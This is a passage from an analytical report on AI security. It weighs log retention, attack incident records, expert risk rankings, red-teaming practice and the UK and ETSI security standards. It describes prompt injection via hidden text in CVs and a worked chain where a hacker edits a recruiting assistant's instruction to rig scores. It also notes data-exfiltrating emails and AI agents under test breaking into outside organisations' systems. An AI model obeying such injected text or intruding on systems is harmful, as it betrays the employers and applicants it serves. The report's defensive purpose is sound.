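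This evidence concerns cats and cars, not groups of people, so it does not prove that training a recruiting assistant to resist hidden text would harm women or older applicants. But it does give the employer a reason to repeat its bias audit after any such training and to check the results by group rather than rely on an average. The employer can also avoid the problem by restricting what the assistant may do, without changing its weights.

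A filter that rejects every CV containing hidden text will also reject applicants who unknowingly used a template that contained it. Software that removes the hidden text and scores the rest treats these applicants fairly and still defeats the attack.

### What the assistant's log would hold

Security staff can't investigate an attack without a record of what the model read and did. For each CV, a full log would contain the extracted text (including anything hidden), the prompt, the score, the explanation, and any searches or emails that followed. This would create a second copy of the CV, which would remain after the applicant was deleted from the main database. The log would also record what recruiters ask the model, including questions they might not want their managers to read.

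An employer could limit the intrusion by treating different parts of the log differently. The periods in this table are examples, and the law may require different ones.

| Record | Kept for | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Full CV text, prompts and answers | 30 days | Two named security staff, after an alert or complaint |
| Text that set off an alert, without the applicant's name or address | One year | Security staff |
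| Times, scores and actions, under a code number | One year | Security staff and bias auditors |
| Explanation sent to the applicant | Until the deadline for appeals | The applicant and whoever hears appeals |

Oksuz and colleagues recommend similar controls for stored explanations, including encryption, limits on access and retention, and a record of who has opened them. These controls also protect the employer, because a log of every applicant's CV is an attractive target for thieves.

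Thirty days is short, however. An applicant who tests a new version of his hidden text every ten days would leave only three or four attempts in the full log at any time. The alerts might catch the others, but only if somebody already knows how to recognise the attack. If staff learn of a new trick in June, they cannot search the CVs they deleted in April.

Deletion can also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination may need the log to prove it. Bias auditors need scores from many months, and they need to know which groups applicants belong to, which is sensitive information. Better design can reduce the number of people who read the log and the amount they see, but the employer still has to choose how long to keep the full text. Each extra month helps investigators and exposes applicants for longer, and the employer should tell applicants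 what it has chosen.

### Hiding from a camera

People can defeat facial recognition by covering enough of the face. Tuovinen and Halunen also describe wearable adversarial examples that leave the face in view, such as specially printed spectacle frames, or stickers on a hat or on the skin.

Suppose the police use cameras at a railway station to look for wanted people. They can argue that they are a legitimate authority under democratic supervision, and that anyone who deliberately confuses the system is interfering with public safety. They can't tell a commuter in disguise who dislikes cameras from a man in disguise who is wanted for assault, and if disguises work, wanted people have the strongest reason to wear them.

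The commuter can reply that she has done nothing wrong and never agreed to let anyone measure her face. Disguising it is her only way to opt out of data collection, much as an artist opts out by using Nightshade. She also can't change her face if someone steals the data, as she could change a stolen password.

The commuter's case is much weaker when facial recognition controls access to something, because fooling the system gives a person access that belongs to others. Someone who avoids recognition in the street usually takes nothing. Tuovinen and Halunen list an attack on a Chinese local government's tax system, which used facial recognition to decide who could enter it. The attackers, who weren't protecting their privacy, got in and obtained $77 million through fraudulent invoices.

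Engineers cannot build a facial recognition camera that only people with good motives can fool. A fix that exposes a wanted man in disguise also exposes a commuter who hides her face for privacy. The operator could give her less reason to hide by immediately deleting every face that matches nobody on the watchlist, but she would have to trust it to do so. Whether she may hide is a choice between public safety and privacy, and legislators are better placed to make it than the engineers who maintain the cameras. A researcher who discovers a new disguise also faces a dilemma, because reporting it to the vendor helps the operator at the expense of people who hide for privacy.

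### Secret weights and outside scrutiny

Keeping a model's weights secret makes them harder to steal, but it also makes the developer's claims about the model harder for outsiders to check.

The main argument for secrecy is that nobody can recall published weights, which is why Sinha and colleagues (2025) considered flaws in openly released models impossible to mitigate. An attacker who has the weights can also train away a model's refusals, or calculate which changes to an input will fool it without sending the developer thousands of suspicious queries.

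Much of what outsiders know about the faults of language models comes from models they could download. Cooper and colleagues' measurements of memorisation (2025) and Microsoft's scanner for backdoors (2026) both require the models' weights. Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested closed models, so they could count only the text the models output, not text the models had memorised but did not output. Downloaded weights also stay the same, so a second team can repeat an audit such as Roy and colleagues' test of CV scoring, whereas a hosted model may change between audits.

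The balance between security and openness depends on what the model can do. A model that is good only at scoring CVs would be of little use to a terrorist, and job applicants would benefit if independent researchers could examine it. Releasing a model that could help someone build a weapon is much riskier. A developer that is unsure can publish later but can't undo a release, which favours caution with the most capable models.

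Developers can get some of the benefits of both openness and security by letting outside auditors examine the weights on the developer's own computers. The public then has to trust the auditors, and the developer may have a say in who they are. Another compromise is to publish a simplified model that imitates the original's decisions. However, Oksuz and colleagues cite a study in which such models could reveal more about who was in the training data than the originals did. Once the simplified model is public, the developer cannot limit how often people query it.

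Secrecy about methods is harder to justify than secrecy about weights. Publishing a defence for AI does help attackers, because the defence, unlike an authentication code, has no secret key to protect it once its design is known. But publication also let Nasr and colleagues discover how weak most of the defences they tested were. If the inventors had kept the designs secret, employers might still be relying on those defences.

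## How many attacks are recorded and how experts rank the risk

Much of the evidence that AI systems are vulnerable comes from researchers who attacked them in tests. If criminals rarely do the same, an employer might do better to spend its budget auditing its recruiting assistant for bias. Public databases record some past attacks, and a survey published in June 2026 shows how experts compare the risk of future attacks with other risks from AI.

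### Six databases in November 2023

Tuovinen and Halunen searched six public databases in November 2023 for attacks on AI that had done real harm. Four of the databases collect AI incidents or flaws: the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC, the AI Vulnerability Database and Where in the World is AI? The other two, which cover cybersecurity in general, are a US government catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited and a European repository of cyber incidents.

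An entry counted only if it met four criteria. A reliable source had to report a real event, which ruled out hypothetical cases and unconfirmed allegations. Someone had to have deliberately exploited a weakness, and the attack had to have caused demonstrable harm. The weakness also had to be in an AI component, not in the ordinary software around it.

The researchers searched the two largest AI databases for words such as "attack" and "hack", and the general databases for words that suggested an AI target, such as "model" and "prompt". They then read and judged each result by hand.

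Six incidents met all four criteria. The AI Incident Database held about 650 incidents at the time and AIAAIC about 1,400. Even allowing for overlap between the two, the six were well under 1% of the total.

| Incident | What the attackers did | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, Microsoft's chatbot | Provoked a bot that learned from its users into inflammatory replies | Twitter users saw hate speech |
| Facebook during the pandemic | Made small changes to posts to get past an AI filter | Users saw false claims about COVID-19 |
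| remoteli.io, a Twitter bot | Took control of it by prompt injection | The bot behaved in ways its owner did not intend |
| TikTok | Uploaded many versions of a suicide video to evade AI moderation | Users saw traumatising content |
| A Chinese local government's tax system | Got past the facial recognition that controlled access | $77 million in fraudulent invoices |
| PyTorch | Substituted a malicious package for one that the AI library needed | An unknown number of people downloaded it |

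Only the tax fraud has a figure for money lost. Four of the other five concern what people saw on social media, and the harm in the remoteli.io case seems to have been mostly embarrassment. The PyTorch case arguably fails the fourth criterion because the attack did not depend on AI.

Another 27 incidents met three criteria fully and the fourth in part. Most were demonstrations by people who meant no harm. In the rest, the attacker had malicious intent, but the harm was unclear or AI played only a marginal role. For eight more, the database gave too little detail to decide, sometimes because the entry only linked to a paywalled article.

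In some of these 41 incidents, people fooled facial recognition with a photograph or a special mask, and identical twins fooled voice recognition. In others, attackers evaded spam filters and malware detectors, or took control of customer service robots and spied through their sensors. In a few cases, prompt injection let an outsider run commands on the computer hosting a chatbot.

### Why the search found so little

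Tuovinen and Halunen offer four explanations. Attackers may seldom exploit weaknesses in AI. Victims may keep quiet about attacks to protect their reputations. They may report attacks to security organisations whose records aren't in the six databases. Or the databases may describe the attacks in words that the search didn't look for. The researchers assume that each explanation plays a part, but say they have no evidence to determine how much.

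Searches of the two general security databases found no relevant incidents, not even partial matches. The search terms may have failed there too, but Tuovinen and Halunen also suggest that the databases' maintainers may not recognise some AI flaws as vulnerabilities, and so may not record them.

A victim may also never learn of an attack. Companies hit by ransomware find out because the criminals lock their files and demand payment. But an applicant who gets an interview through hidden text has good reason not to reveal it, and the employer sees only a candidate who is weaker than his score suggested. Data theft through an agent can also go unnoticed, as the ShadowLeak demonstration showed.

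Still, the first explanation deserves some weight. Tuovinen and Halunen cited an estimate that cybercrime costs the world around ten trillion dollars a year, and they saw no sign that attacks on AI made up an appreciable part of that. They thought criminals might not yet have found a dependable way to make money from such attacks, but that this could change quickly.

The search took place a year after the public release of ChatGPT, when few employers had an AI assistant that could read an email from a stranger and act on it. A low count from that period is reasonable evidence that attacks on AI were then a small part of cybercrime, but it is much weaker evidence about 2026, because the attacks that now cause the most concern target AI agents.

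### Demonstrations, attempts and losses

Reports of AI attacks often treat a researcher's demonstration, a criminal's attempt and an actual loss as equally serious. Some later cases look different when these three categories are separated.

| Case | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, 2025 | Researchers showed that one email could make an assistant send out private data | Demonstrations, with no theft described |
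| Hidden text in real CVs, published in 2026 | About 1% of the files on a hiring platform contained it | Attempts at most, with no effect on hiring established |
| Postmark connector, 2025 | An update secretly copied users' emails to an outside address | A real attack, but through ordinary malicious code |
| Copying of Claude, 2026 | Anthropic alleged over 16 million exchanges through fraudulent accounts | An allegation, with the loss unmeasured |
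| Agents under test, 2026 | AI agents broke into the systems of outside organisations | Real intrusions, but AI was mainly the intruder |

None of these clearly meets all four of Tuovinen and Halunen's criteria. The Postmark connector comes closest, and it would pass if they applied the fourth criterion as loosely as they did to PyTorch. These are only a handful of cases, so repeating the whole search would probably find some that qualify. But even attacks that made headlines in the security press tend to lack either a proven loss or a weakness specific to AI.

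Criminals seem to have become more interested in attacking AI agents. In *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Underhill (2026) reported in August that they were developing tools to do so. People usually build tools for attacks they expect to repeat, so this is a sign that some criminals now think such attacks can make money. However, tools can be developed or sold without any theft taking place, and their existence does not show how many attacks succeed.

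Newer databases make some of the sorting easier. The MIT AI Risk Initiative runs a tracker that classifies reported incidents by type of risk, cause, kind of harm and severity, so users can separate security incidents from cases of bias, which Tuovinen and Halunen had to do by hand. The tracker still excludes incidents that nobody noticed or reported.

### A rate from real CVs

The rate of attack in ordinary use is more informative than a list of incidents because it shows how common attacks are. In their CV study, Zhang and colleagues found hidden text in about 1% of the real files they searched. Fewer than a tenth of those insertions included an explicit instruction, so less than about 0.1% of the files contained hidden instructions to the software.

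An employer with 50,000 applicants a year could expect, at that rate, fewer than 50 CVs containing explicit hidden instructions. In Roy and colleagues' tests, such instructions worked about 96% of the time without precautions and less than 6% of the time with them. Combining the figures gives

50,000 × 0.001 × 0.96 = 48

successful attacks a year at most without precautions, and about three with them. The two studies used different CVs and different hidden text, so this is good only for a rough idea of scale. The 450 or more CVs whose hidden text contains no explicit instruction might also get higher scores because of it, although nobody has shown that they do.

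Forty-eight undeserved scores in a year would matter to the applicants who lost interviews because of them, but would be a small problem compared with a bias that affected half of all applicants. Attacks would be a bigger concern if the assistant had wider powers, because the risk depends on how much damage each successful attack can do as well as how often attacks happen.

The figures also come from a single hiring platform, and applicants are unusual attackers because each has a strong motive and an obvious way to give the model a document. The rate could be far lower in supplier invoices, or far higher on web pages written to trick shopping agents.

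### What 272 experts were asked

Expert opinion can cover attacks that have not happened yet. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read a summary of one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran from September to November 2025. It began with 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds.

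The experts considered 24 risks from AI over five years. One is "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks", which covers flaws in AI systems, in the tools developers use to build them and in hardware. This risk closely matches the meaning of AI security. A separate risk, which the researchers shorten to "weapons and cyberattacks", concerns people who use AI to write malware or develop weapons.

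For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). If an expert gave the levels 10%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 15%, the severity score would be

(1 × 0.10) + (2 × 0.20) + (3 × 0.25) + (4 × 0.30) + (5 × 0.15) = 3.2

Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or the global collapse of democracy. Experts gave separate answers for business as usual, in which governments and organisations take no additional measures against AI risks, and for a future in which they make practical and cost-effective efforts.

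### Where AI security came

AI security was not among the five risks with the highest severity scores. The study lists scores only for those five, but its other results limit what the figures for AI security can be.

| Risk | Severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
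| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |
| AI security | 3.44 or less | 5% to about 18% | 5% to 10% |

The ranges follow from these results. With mitigation, only five of the 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe, and AI security was not one of them. All 24 had at least a 5% chance. The largest drops from mitigation were 8 to 10 percentage points, and AI security's was not among them, so its chance without mitigation can't have been much above 18%. Mitigation also lowered every severity score by at least 0.36 points, so AI security's score with mitigation was 3.08 or less.

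AI security's rank of sixth or lower is less informative than it sounds, because only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth. The ranking also mixes different kinds of harm, so a risk of frequent moderate losses can rank above a risk of rare disasters. The experts gave dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics the same severity score, but they put the probability of catastrophe about five percentage points higher for dangerous capabilities.

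The absolute figures arguably matter more than the rank. A 5% chance of losing at least $100 billion is an expected loss of at least $5 billion, which would justify a lot of work on prevention even if ten other risks were worse. This calculation assumes the catastrophe is financial and the experts' probabilities are about right.

The probabilities are open to doubt. Saeri and colleagues point out that their participants were specialists in AI risk with no record as forecasters, and that specialists often assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. Some participants volunteered, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Only the 103 experts who claimed expertise in AI security could rate it, and they may think about attacks more than most people do.

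These problems affected every risk in the study, so comparisons between risks are probably more reliable than the probabilities themselves. The comparisons can still mislead, because specialists in one field may be more pessimistic than specialists in another. The number of raters also ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

The estimates are also hard to reconcile with the incident record. $100 billion would be 1% of one year's cybercrime, estimated at $10 trillion, and Tuovinen and Halunen thought attacks on AI made up far less than a noticeable share. The experts were predicting five years of growth in the use of AI, including in banks and government, so their estimates and Tuovinen and Halunen's view could both be right. But six incidents from 2023 or earlier are not enough to check a forecast for 2030.

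### Security flaws behind other risks

A ranking of 24 separate risks may understate the importance of a risk that feeds into others. Suppose a criminal steals the weights of a model that can help design weapons, removes its refusals and uses it. A weakness in AI security allowed the theft, but most of the harm would be counted under dangerous capabilities or under weapons and cyberattacks, which both rank in the top five. Similarly, if an attacker makes a recruiting assistant reject women, the result looks like discrimination rather than a security failure.

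The researchers acknowledge that some risks could reasonably belong in two categories, although the taxonomy they used assigned each risk to the one that seemed most relevant. They also list protecting model weights and filtering inputs among the measures that could reduce many risks at once. These are security measures, so some of the benefit of securing AI would appear in the figures for other risks.

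This supports the argument that fairness and safety depend on security, but not every risk on the list is a security problem. A company can use AI to concentrate economic power, and a model can invent false information, without anyone breaking into a system. Even for weapons and cyberattacks, a criminal can often use a model as its developer intended, in which case better protection of the model would not prevent the harm.

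Experts in the study judged finance and insurance highly vulnerable to weaknesses in AI security. They considered companies that supply computing power and data largely insulated from AI risks, but AI security was one of a few exceptions. A flaw in a cloud provider's systems could affect thousands of customers, so it makes sense that such companies would worry more about intruders than about overreliance on chatbots.

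### Comparing attention with fairness and copyright

Whether security is neglected depends on both how much attention it gets and how much harm it could prevent. The Delphi study provides one indirect measure of attention, because participants said which risks they had expertise in and could name as many as they liked.

| Field | Experts who claimed expertise | Share of the 272 |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 59.9% |
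| Loss of privacy | 106 | 39.0% |
| AI security | 103 | 37.9% |
| Unfair discrimination | 100 | 36.8% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 89 | 32.7% |
| Devaluation of human effort and creativity | 51 | 18.8% |

This group had about as many specialists in AI security as in discrimination, which is mild evidence that security is not being neglected in favor of work on bias. However, the researchers recruited people who work on AI risk, and a similar survey of security engineers or company lawyers would give different results.

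Copyright is not listed by name among the 24 risks. The nearest category is the devaluation of human effort, which includes AI systems that reproduce art, music and writing. The definition of privacy loss mentions confidential intellectual property, which describes trade secrets better than published novels. Courts have dealt with copyright for years, so its absence from the list is a poor measure of the attention it receives. Identifiable owners who want payment can sue whether or not a risk taxonomy includes copyright.

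The list also has two headings about unequal treatment and one about AI security, but the number of headings depends on how the researchers divided the subject and doesn't measure how much people care about each issue. Counting documents has the same weakness, since Jobin and colleagues' review of ethics guidelines gave fairness its own heading but didn't give security one.

Participants also chose up to three risks that worried them most. If everyone had chosen three and the choices had been spread evenly over the 24 risks, 12.5% of participants would have chosen each one. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen by 26.8%, more than any other risk, and AI security was again outside the top five. The experts were mostly worried about what people would do with AI, though the word "cyberattacks" could easily make the result look like support for securing AI systems.

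Complaints that security gets too much attention are similarly ambiguous. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* says that policymakers often give immediate attention to risks tied to cybersecurity, misuse and national security, while treating fairness, transparency and the effects on workers as much less urgent. The UK's renaming of its AI institute fits that description, but there too, concern about criminals using AI did not necessarily extend to protecting AI systems themselves.

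Companies' behaviour would be better evidence than lists of concerns. Most of the vendors in Piao and colleagues' survey had no policy that mentioned AI flaws, which suggests that many have not prepared for reports about AI security. The survey can't show that vendors treat AI security worse than fairness or copyright, because nobody asked the same vendors how people could report bias or copying.

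To test fairly for neglect, researchers would need to ask the same firms what they spend on each problem, then estimate how much harm another dollar would prevent. The estimate may be harder to get. Saeri and colleagues asked how severe each risk was and who should deal with it, but not which measures work or what they cost. A moderate risk with a cheap remedy can deserve money before a worse one that nobody knows how to reduce. For example, restricting what the recruiting assistant can do is fairly cheap, but making its model immune to hidden text may be impossible.

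Employers may still need to attend to AI security despite the few recorded losses, though an alarming probability from experts doesn't prove that they have ignored it. An employer can get better evidence about its own risk by comparing the text its software extracts from each CV with the text visible on the page. After a few thousand applications, it would know how often applicants hide text, and it could run the affected CVs with and without the hidden text to see whether the scores change.

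## What conventional security still covers and what AI standards add

An attacker who wants job applicants' files can hide an instruction in a CV and hope that a company's AI recruiting assistant emails him the files. He can also guess a recruiter's password. Some security specialists argue that AI needs no security discipline of its own, because such an assistant is mostly ordinary software and attackers take the easiest way in, which security staff have usually known about for years.

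Writing for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Lai and Spring call AI "a type of software system" in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*. They argue that AI, like any other software, must be secure by design. This means that its maker treats customers' security as a core business requirement from the first plans until the product's retirement. OODA Loop's *US CISA Urges Security by Design for AI* (2023) reports the agency's warning that machine learning code is especially difficult and expensive to fix after deployment. Two months later, CISA (2023) and its foreign partners extended their general guidance on secure design to makers of AI systems and models.

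Lai and Spring accept that some attacks are specific to AI but argue that these matter mainly if the rest of the system is already secure. Someone who wants to change a model's output can craft an adversarial example, but they can get the same result by breaking into the computer that runs the model and changing the output there.

### Measures that carry over unchanged

Several standard measures protect the recruiting assistant even if the people applying them know nothing about language models.

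Access control determines who may read the CV database, edit the assistant's instructions or copy its weights. Isolation stops a break-in from spreading. If the program that opens applicants' PDFs runs in a sealed-off environment, a malicious file that takes it over can't reach the database. Lai and Spring recommend similar caution with programs that load model files, which can contain hostile code.

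Least privilege means giving each program and person only the permissions they need, so an assistant that only scores CVs gets no access to email. Updates remove known flaws from the libraries and operating system the model runs on. Logs let staff work out what an intruder did.

Other security practices need only small extensions to cover AI. Lai and Spring want component lists to include models and their data, and they want AI developers to use CVE numbers. These numbers work better for flaws in the software around a model than for jailbreaks, but that software makes up most of an AI product.

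### From an old library to a rigged score

An attacker can also use an ordinary software flaw to attack the model. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) gives the example of a code injection flaw that lets an attacker alter a model's input, which makes prompt injection possible.

Suppose a dishonest recruitment agency wants an employer to shortlist its candidates. The employer's careers site uses an outdated library with a published flaw, and a hacker working for the agency exploits it to run commands on the web server. The server only needs to update job advertisements, but whoever set it up gave it permission to change the whole database, including the instruction that the assistant places before every CV. The hacker edits that instruction to tell the model to give at least 90 points to any CV that mentions the agency.

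The attack is now a prompt injection that is hard to detect from the CVs, because they contain no hidden instructions for a filter to find. Training the model to prioritize the employer's text over the applicant's makes it more likely to follow the hostile sentence, which is in the employer's text.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues at Intel analyse such chains by what the attacker can do to each asset. Here the hacker can change one component of the model's input arbitrarily. He can't alter the CVs themselves, but he can contribute to the whole input and so influence the output. Although his power usually shrinks at each step, the agency needs only some influence over the score.

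Ordinary security could have stopped or exposed the attack at every step.

| Step | Ordinary measure |
|---|---|
| The hacker exploits the old library | Install the update |
| The web server changes the assistant's instruction | Let the server write only to job advertisements |
| The added sentence stays in place | Log every change to the instruction and require a second person's approval |
| The agency's candidates get 90 points | Review the scores for unexplained jumps |

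An attack on the model can also spread to ordinary software. Hidden text in a CV might make the model return a database command where the software expects an applicant's name. If the software inserts that output directly into an SQL query, the prompt injection leads to an SQL injection. A parameterised query would prevent the SQL injection even if the prompt injection succeeded.

### The easiest way in for whom?

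Lai and Spring's order of priorities makes sense in the case of the agency's hacker. He could exploit an old library, so making the model more robust would have achieved little while that library was in use.

An ordinary job applicant probably can't break into an employer's server, but he can hide instructions for its AI model in white text on his CV. For him, the model is the easiest way in, even if the employer's other systems are poorly secured. The EchoLeak attack likewise required only an email that Copilot would later retrieve.

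The easiest way to attack an AI system depends on the attacker's skills and on what the system accepts from strangers. An employer whose assistant reads strangers' documents and can send email should restrict the assistant even if its other software isn't yet secure. The most useful restriction is least privilege, an ordinary security measure, but recognizing that the assistant needs it takes some understanding of prompt injection.

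Lai and Spring acknowledge that hostile inputs to a classifier differ in practice from the malformed inputs that other software has to reject, though they consider the two conceptually similar. They also expect AI to require additions to some security practices, including data management. They disagree with supporters of separate AI security largely about where to start.

### One red team or two

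A red team looks for weaknesses in a system by attacking it with the owner's permission. In conventional security, the team imitates a particular kind of opponent, such as a criminal gang, and uses whatever route that opponent would choose. AI red teams developed later, and many concentrate on making a model produce forbidden output.

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming should be a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming. They draw on an earlier review that sorted 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams by stage of the exercise. All the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. The cyber papers covered the stages much more fully, while none of the AI papers covered agreeing the scope in advance, scanning for reachable systems, analysing the weaknesses found or exploiting ordinary software.

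The contrast is probably smaller in practice. A paper counts as AI red-teaming largely because it attacks an AI model, so some of the difference comes from how the reviewers sorted the literature. Companies may also run combined exercises without writing them up. The missing stages still matter, because neither kind of team would be likely to find the agency's attack if one tested only the careers site and the other only the model.

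Sinha and colleagues think AI teams could borrow three things from the older field:

- Threat models based on real opponents. Some jailbreak research counts it as a success when a model reveals something the user could have found with a web search.
- Rules of engagement, which the red team and the owner agree beforehand. They set out what the team may attack, what legal protection it has, and who will fix and publish the flaws.
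- Maintained tools. Cyber teams have collections such as Kali Linux and Metasploit, while most AI tools are research code that covers only the model.

Cyber teams would also have to adapt by repeating tests whose results vary, looking for rare failures, and bringing in outside experts, such as psychologists for a chatbot that might harm users' mental health. Testers who read disturbing output all day may need support too. Sinha and colleagues note that cyber red-teaming has already adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected household devices.

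Some people take the rival view that AI and software differ in kind and each needs red teams that concentrate on its own problems. They want new centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws, and AI bug bounties with their own rules. They fear that applying cybersecurity practices to AI would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly.

Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers ignore such divisions, and that parts that are secure separately can be insecure together. This is a strong argument for joint exercises, but it doesn't settle who should handle reports. Their example of poor coordination is a method of extracting training data that researchers reported to OpenAI. OpenAI fixed the flaw, and Google later released models with the same weakness. Preventing this requires someone who can recognise that a flaw in one company's model probably affects another's,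 and who knows whom to tell. A new centre could employ such people, but so could an existing one, which would already have contacts at the companies that make the surrounding software. Joint red teams and AI specialists at the existing disclosure centres would meet most of the rival view's practical concerns.

### How far the old testing methods reach

In November 2024, Spring and Bawa extended CISA's position to testing in *AI Red Teaming*. They argue that AI evaluations belong within the methods engineers have used to test software for more than four decades, and they answer three common reasons for treating AI separately.

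Testers of AI have to consider safety as well as security, as do testers of other software. In the 1980s, for example, flaws in the software of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine led to several deaths. The cause was a race condition, an error that is hard to reproduce because it appears only when operations happen in the wrong order.

AI must work reliably in situations its developers did not foresee. Automatic brakes in cars must do the same when they encounter unexpected pedestrians or slippery roads.

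Spring and Bawa question the last claimed difference between AI and other software, that AI is unpredictable because a tiny change in input can transform the result. They point to a flaw in NGINX, a popular web server, where changing as little as one byte of network input could give an attacker control of the machine. They also cite Rice's theorem, the mathematical result that no general method can decide non-trivial questions about the behaviour of every possible program.

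These examples show that security staff have long tested unpredictable systems and needn't start again for AI. They are less convincing as a guide to fixing what the tests find, because NGINX's developers could patch the flaw, whereas nobody can patch a language model's general susceptibility to hostile text. Despite Rice's theorem, engineers can also still prove useful facts about particular programs, such as the safety of a parameterised query.

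### What the UK consultation asked

In January 2025 the UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*. The introduction justifies a separate code by AI's "distinct differences to software", listing data poisoning, model obfuscation, indirect prompt injection and differences in how organisations manage data. The code still treats AI security as a subset of cybersecurity and tells readers to use it as an addendum to the government's code for software in general.

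The UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports the results of a consultation that ran from May to August 2024. The government asked whether people agreed with its plan to write a voluntary code and then turn it into a global standard. Of the 123 respondents, 116 answered this question. Among those, 80% agreed, 11% disagreed and 9% didn't know.

Some opponents thought no new standard was needed, while others wanted the government to make security requirements compulsory at once. Only 32 respondents on either side gave reasons, so each position may represent just a few people.

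The 80% is weak evidence that AI needs separate rules, though it is good evidence that the plan appealed to the organisations and specialists who took part. People chose whether to respond, and many of the individual respondents worked in cybersecurity or IT, so they would have had a professional interest in the subject. Someone who regards AI as ordinary software could also welcome a voluntary addendum.

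Support for the individual principles was also high, between 83% and 90%. Respondents were less satisfied with the detail. Of the 107 who answered, 45% thought the draft was detailed enough to improve security, 32% thought it wasn't and 23% didn't know. The government incorrectly described the 45% as a majority, but it did commission a guide to putting the code into practice. It also added a thirteenth principle, on disposing of data and models.

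### Sorting the thirteen principles

The code uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, although the whole document is voluntary. For each principle, the table shows what comes from general software security and what the principle adds for AI. The last column is a judgement, and a few principles could reasonably be classified differently.

| Principle | Familiar from software security | Added for AI | Mainly |
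|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Awareness | Regular security training | Lessons on AI threats | Software |
| 2. Secure design | Minimal permissions, checks on suppliers | Resistance to adversarial attacks, records of datasets and prompts | Both |
| 3. Threats and risks | Threat modelling | Data poisoning, attacks that infer training data, warnings about unresolved threats | Both |
| 4. Human responsibility | Little | Outputs that people can assess, technical support for human oversight | AI |
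| 5. Assets | Inventories, version control, recovery plans | Protection for weights and training data | Software |
| 6. Infrastructure | Access control, separate development environments, disclosure policy | Query limits to hinder model extraction | Software |
| 7. Supply chain | Secure sourcing, reasons for using poorly documented components | Repeated evaluation of other developers' models | Software |
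| 8. Documentation | Hashes, records of changes | Sources of training data, log of changes to prompts | AI |
| 9. Testing | Security tests before release, independent testers | Checks on what outputs reveal about the model or its data | Both |
| 10. Users | Guidance, news of updates, help after an incident | Whether users' data will retrain the model | Software |
| 11. Updates | Patches | Plans for flaws that no update can fix, new tests after major updates | Both |
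| 12. Monitoring | Logs of system and user actions | Signs of poisoning or gradual change, monitoring of internal states | Both |
| 13. Disposal | Secure deletion | Care when a model or training data changes hands | Software |

Six of the thirteen mainly restate software security, five restate it with substantial additions, and two are mainly about AI. This supports CISA's claim that most of the work is familiar. It also shows why an employer's existing software policy would leave gaps, since it probably wouldn't mention where a model's training data came from.

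The most distinctive requirement is that developers tell the organisation running the system about threats they can't resolve. The organisation then has to take those threats into account and warn its users. For the recruiting assistant, the model's developer would explain that hidden text may sometimes work, and the employer would limit what the assistant can do and warn recruiters not to trust a surprising score. Makers of ordinary software also warn customers about flaws, but they usually expect to patch them later.

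The documentation rules are useful against poisoning. Developers have to record where they got public training data, and the code recommends noting the address of each page and when they copied it. If someone later reports that a website carried poisoned text between two dates, a developer can use these records to check whether the model was trained on it. The records don't show whether the poisoned text affected the model.

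Some familiar requirements would make a big difference if companies followed them. For example, developers and operators must publish a clear policy for reporting vulnerabilities, but many of the AI vendors in Piao and colleagues' survey lacked one.

Other provisions are harder to apply. One requires organisations to ensure that their systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks". No employer could literally ensure this for an assistant that reads CVs, because the government's own cybersecurity centre doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection. Another provision allows for a higher level of risk to remain in AI systems despite the controls. The sensible reading is that organisations should limit the damage an attack on the model can do, but the code doesn't define how much is acceptable.

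The code also leaves a gap for job applicants. It defines end-users as people who use an AI system, which fits recruiters, and "affected entities" as people and technologies that are *not* directly affected by AI systems or by decisions based on their output. An applicant whom the assistant rejects is directly affected, so on a literal reading he belongs to neither group. This is probably unintended, since the second category was added after respondents complained that the draft overlooked people whom AI affects. But these definitions determine whom an organisation should help after an attack.

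### From a British code to a European standard

The government took its code to ETSI, one of three standards organisations that the European Union officially recognises. It chose ETSI because industry has a large role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast.

The technical specification that ETSI (2025) announced in April 2025 divides the 13 principles into 72 items that an organisation can track. A full European Standard, EN 304 223, followed in December. National standards bodies have until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standard, according to ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026). Companion documents explain how to apply the requirements and assess whether a system meets them.

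The standard repeats much of the British text word for word, including the puzzling definition of affected entities. One passage even explains a category of people by what others are expected to do under "the voluntary Code".

In its announcement, ETSI (2026) calls AI a distinct cybersecurity challenge and describes the standard as combining established practice with new measures. It also planned a report applying the principles to generative AI, which would cover deepfakes, misinformation and copyright. The committee responsible for AI security is thus taking on subjects that the standard mostly leaves out. This may help companies that face all these problems, but it could also make the security requirements harder to find.

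### NIST adapts its existing catalogue

NIST's approach is closer to CISA's. Its SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use to protect their computer systems. NIST is writing "overlays" for AI, each of which selects controls from the catalogue and explains how to apply them to one kind of system. For example, the catalogue already includes least privilege, so an overlay for agents could explain how to apply it to an assistant with access to email.

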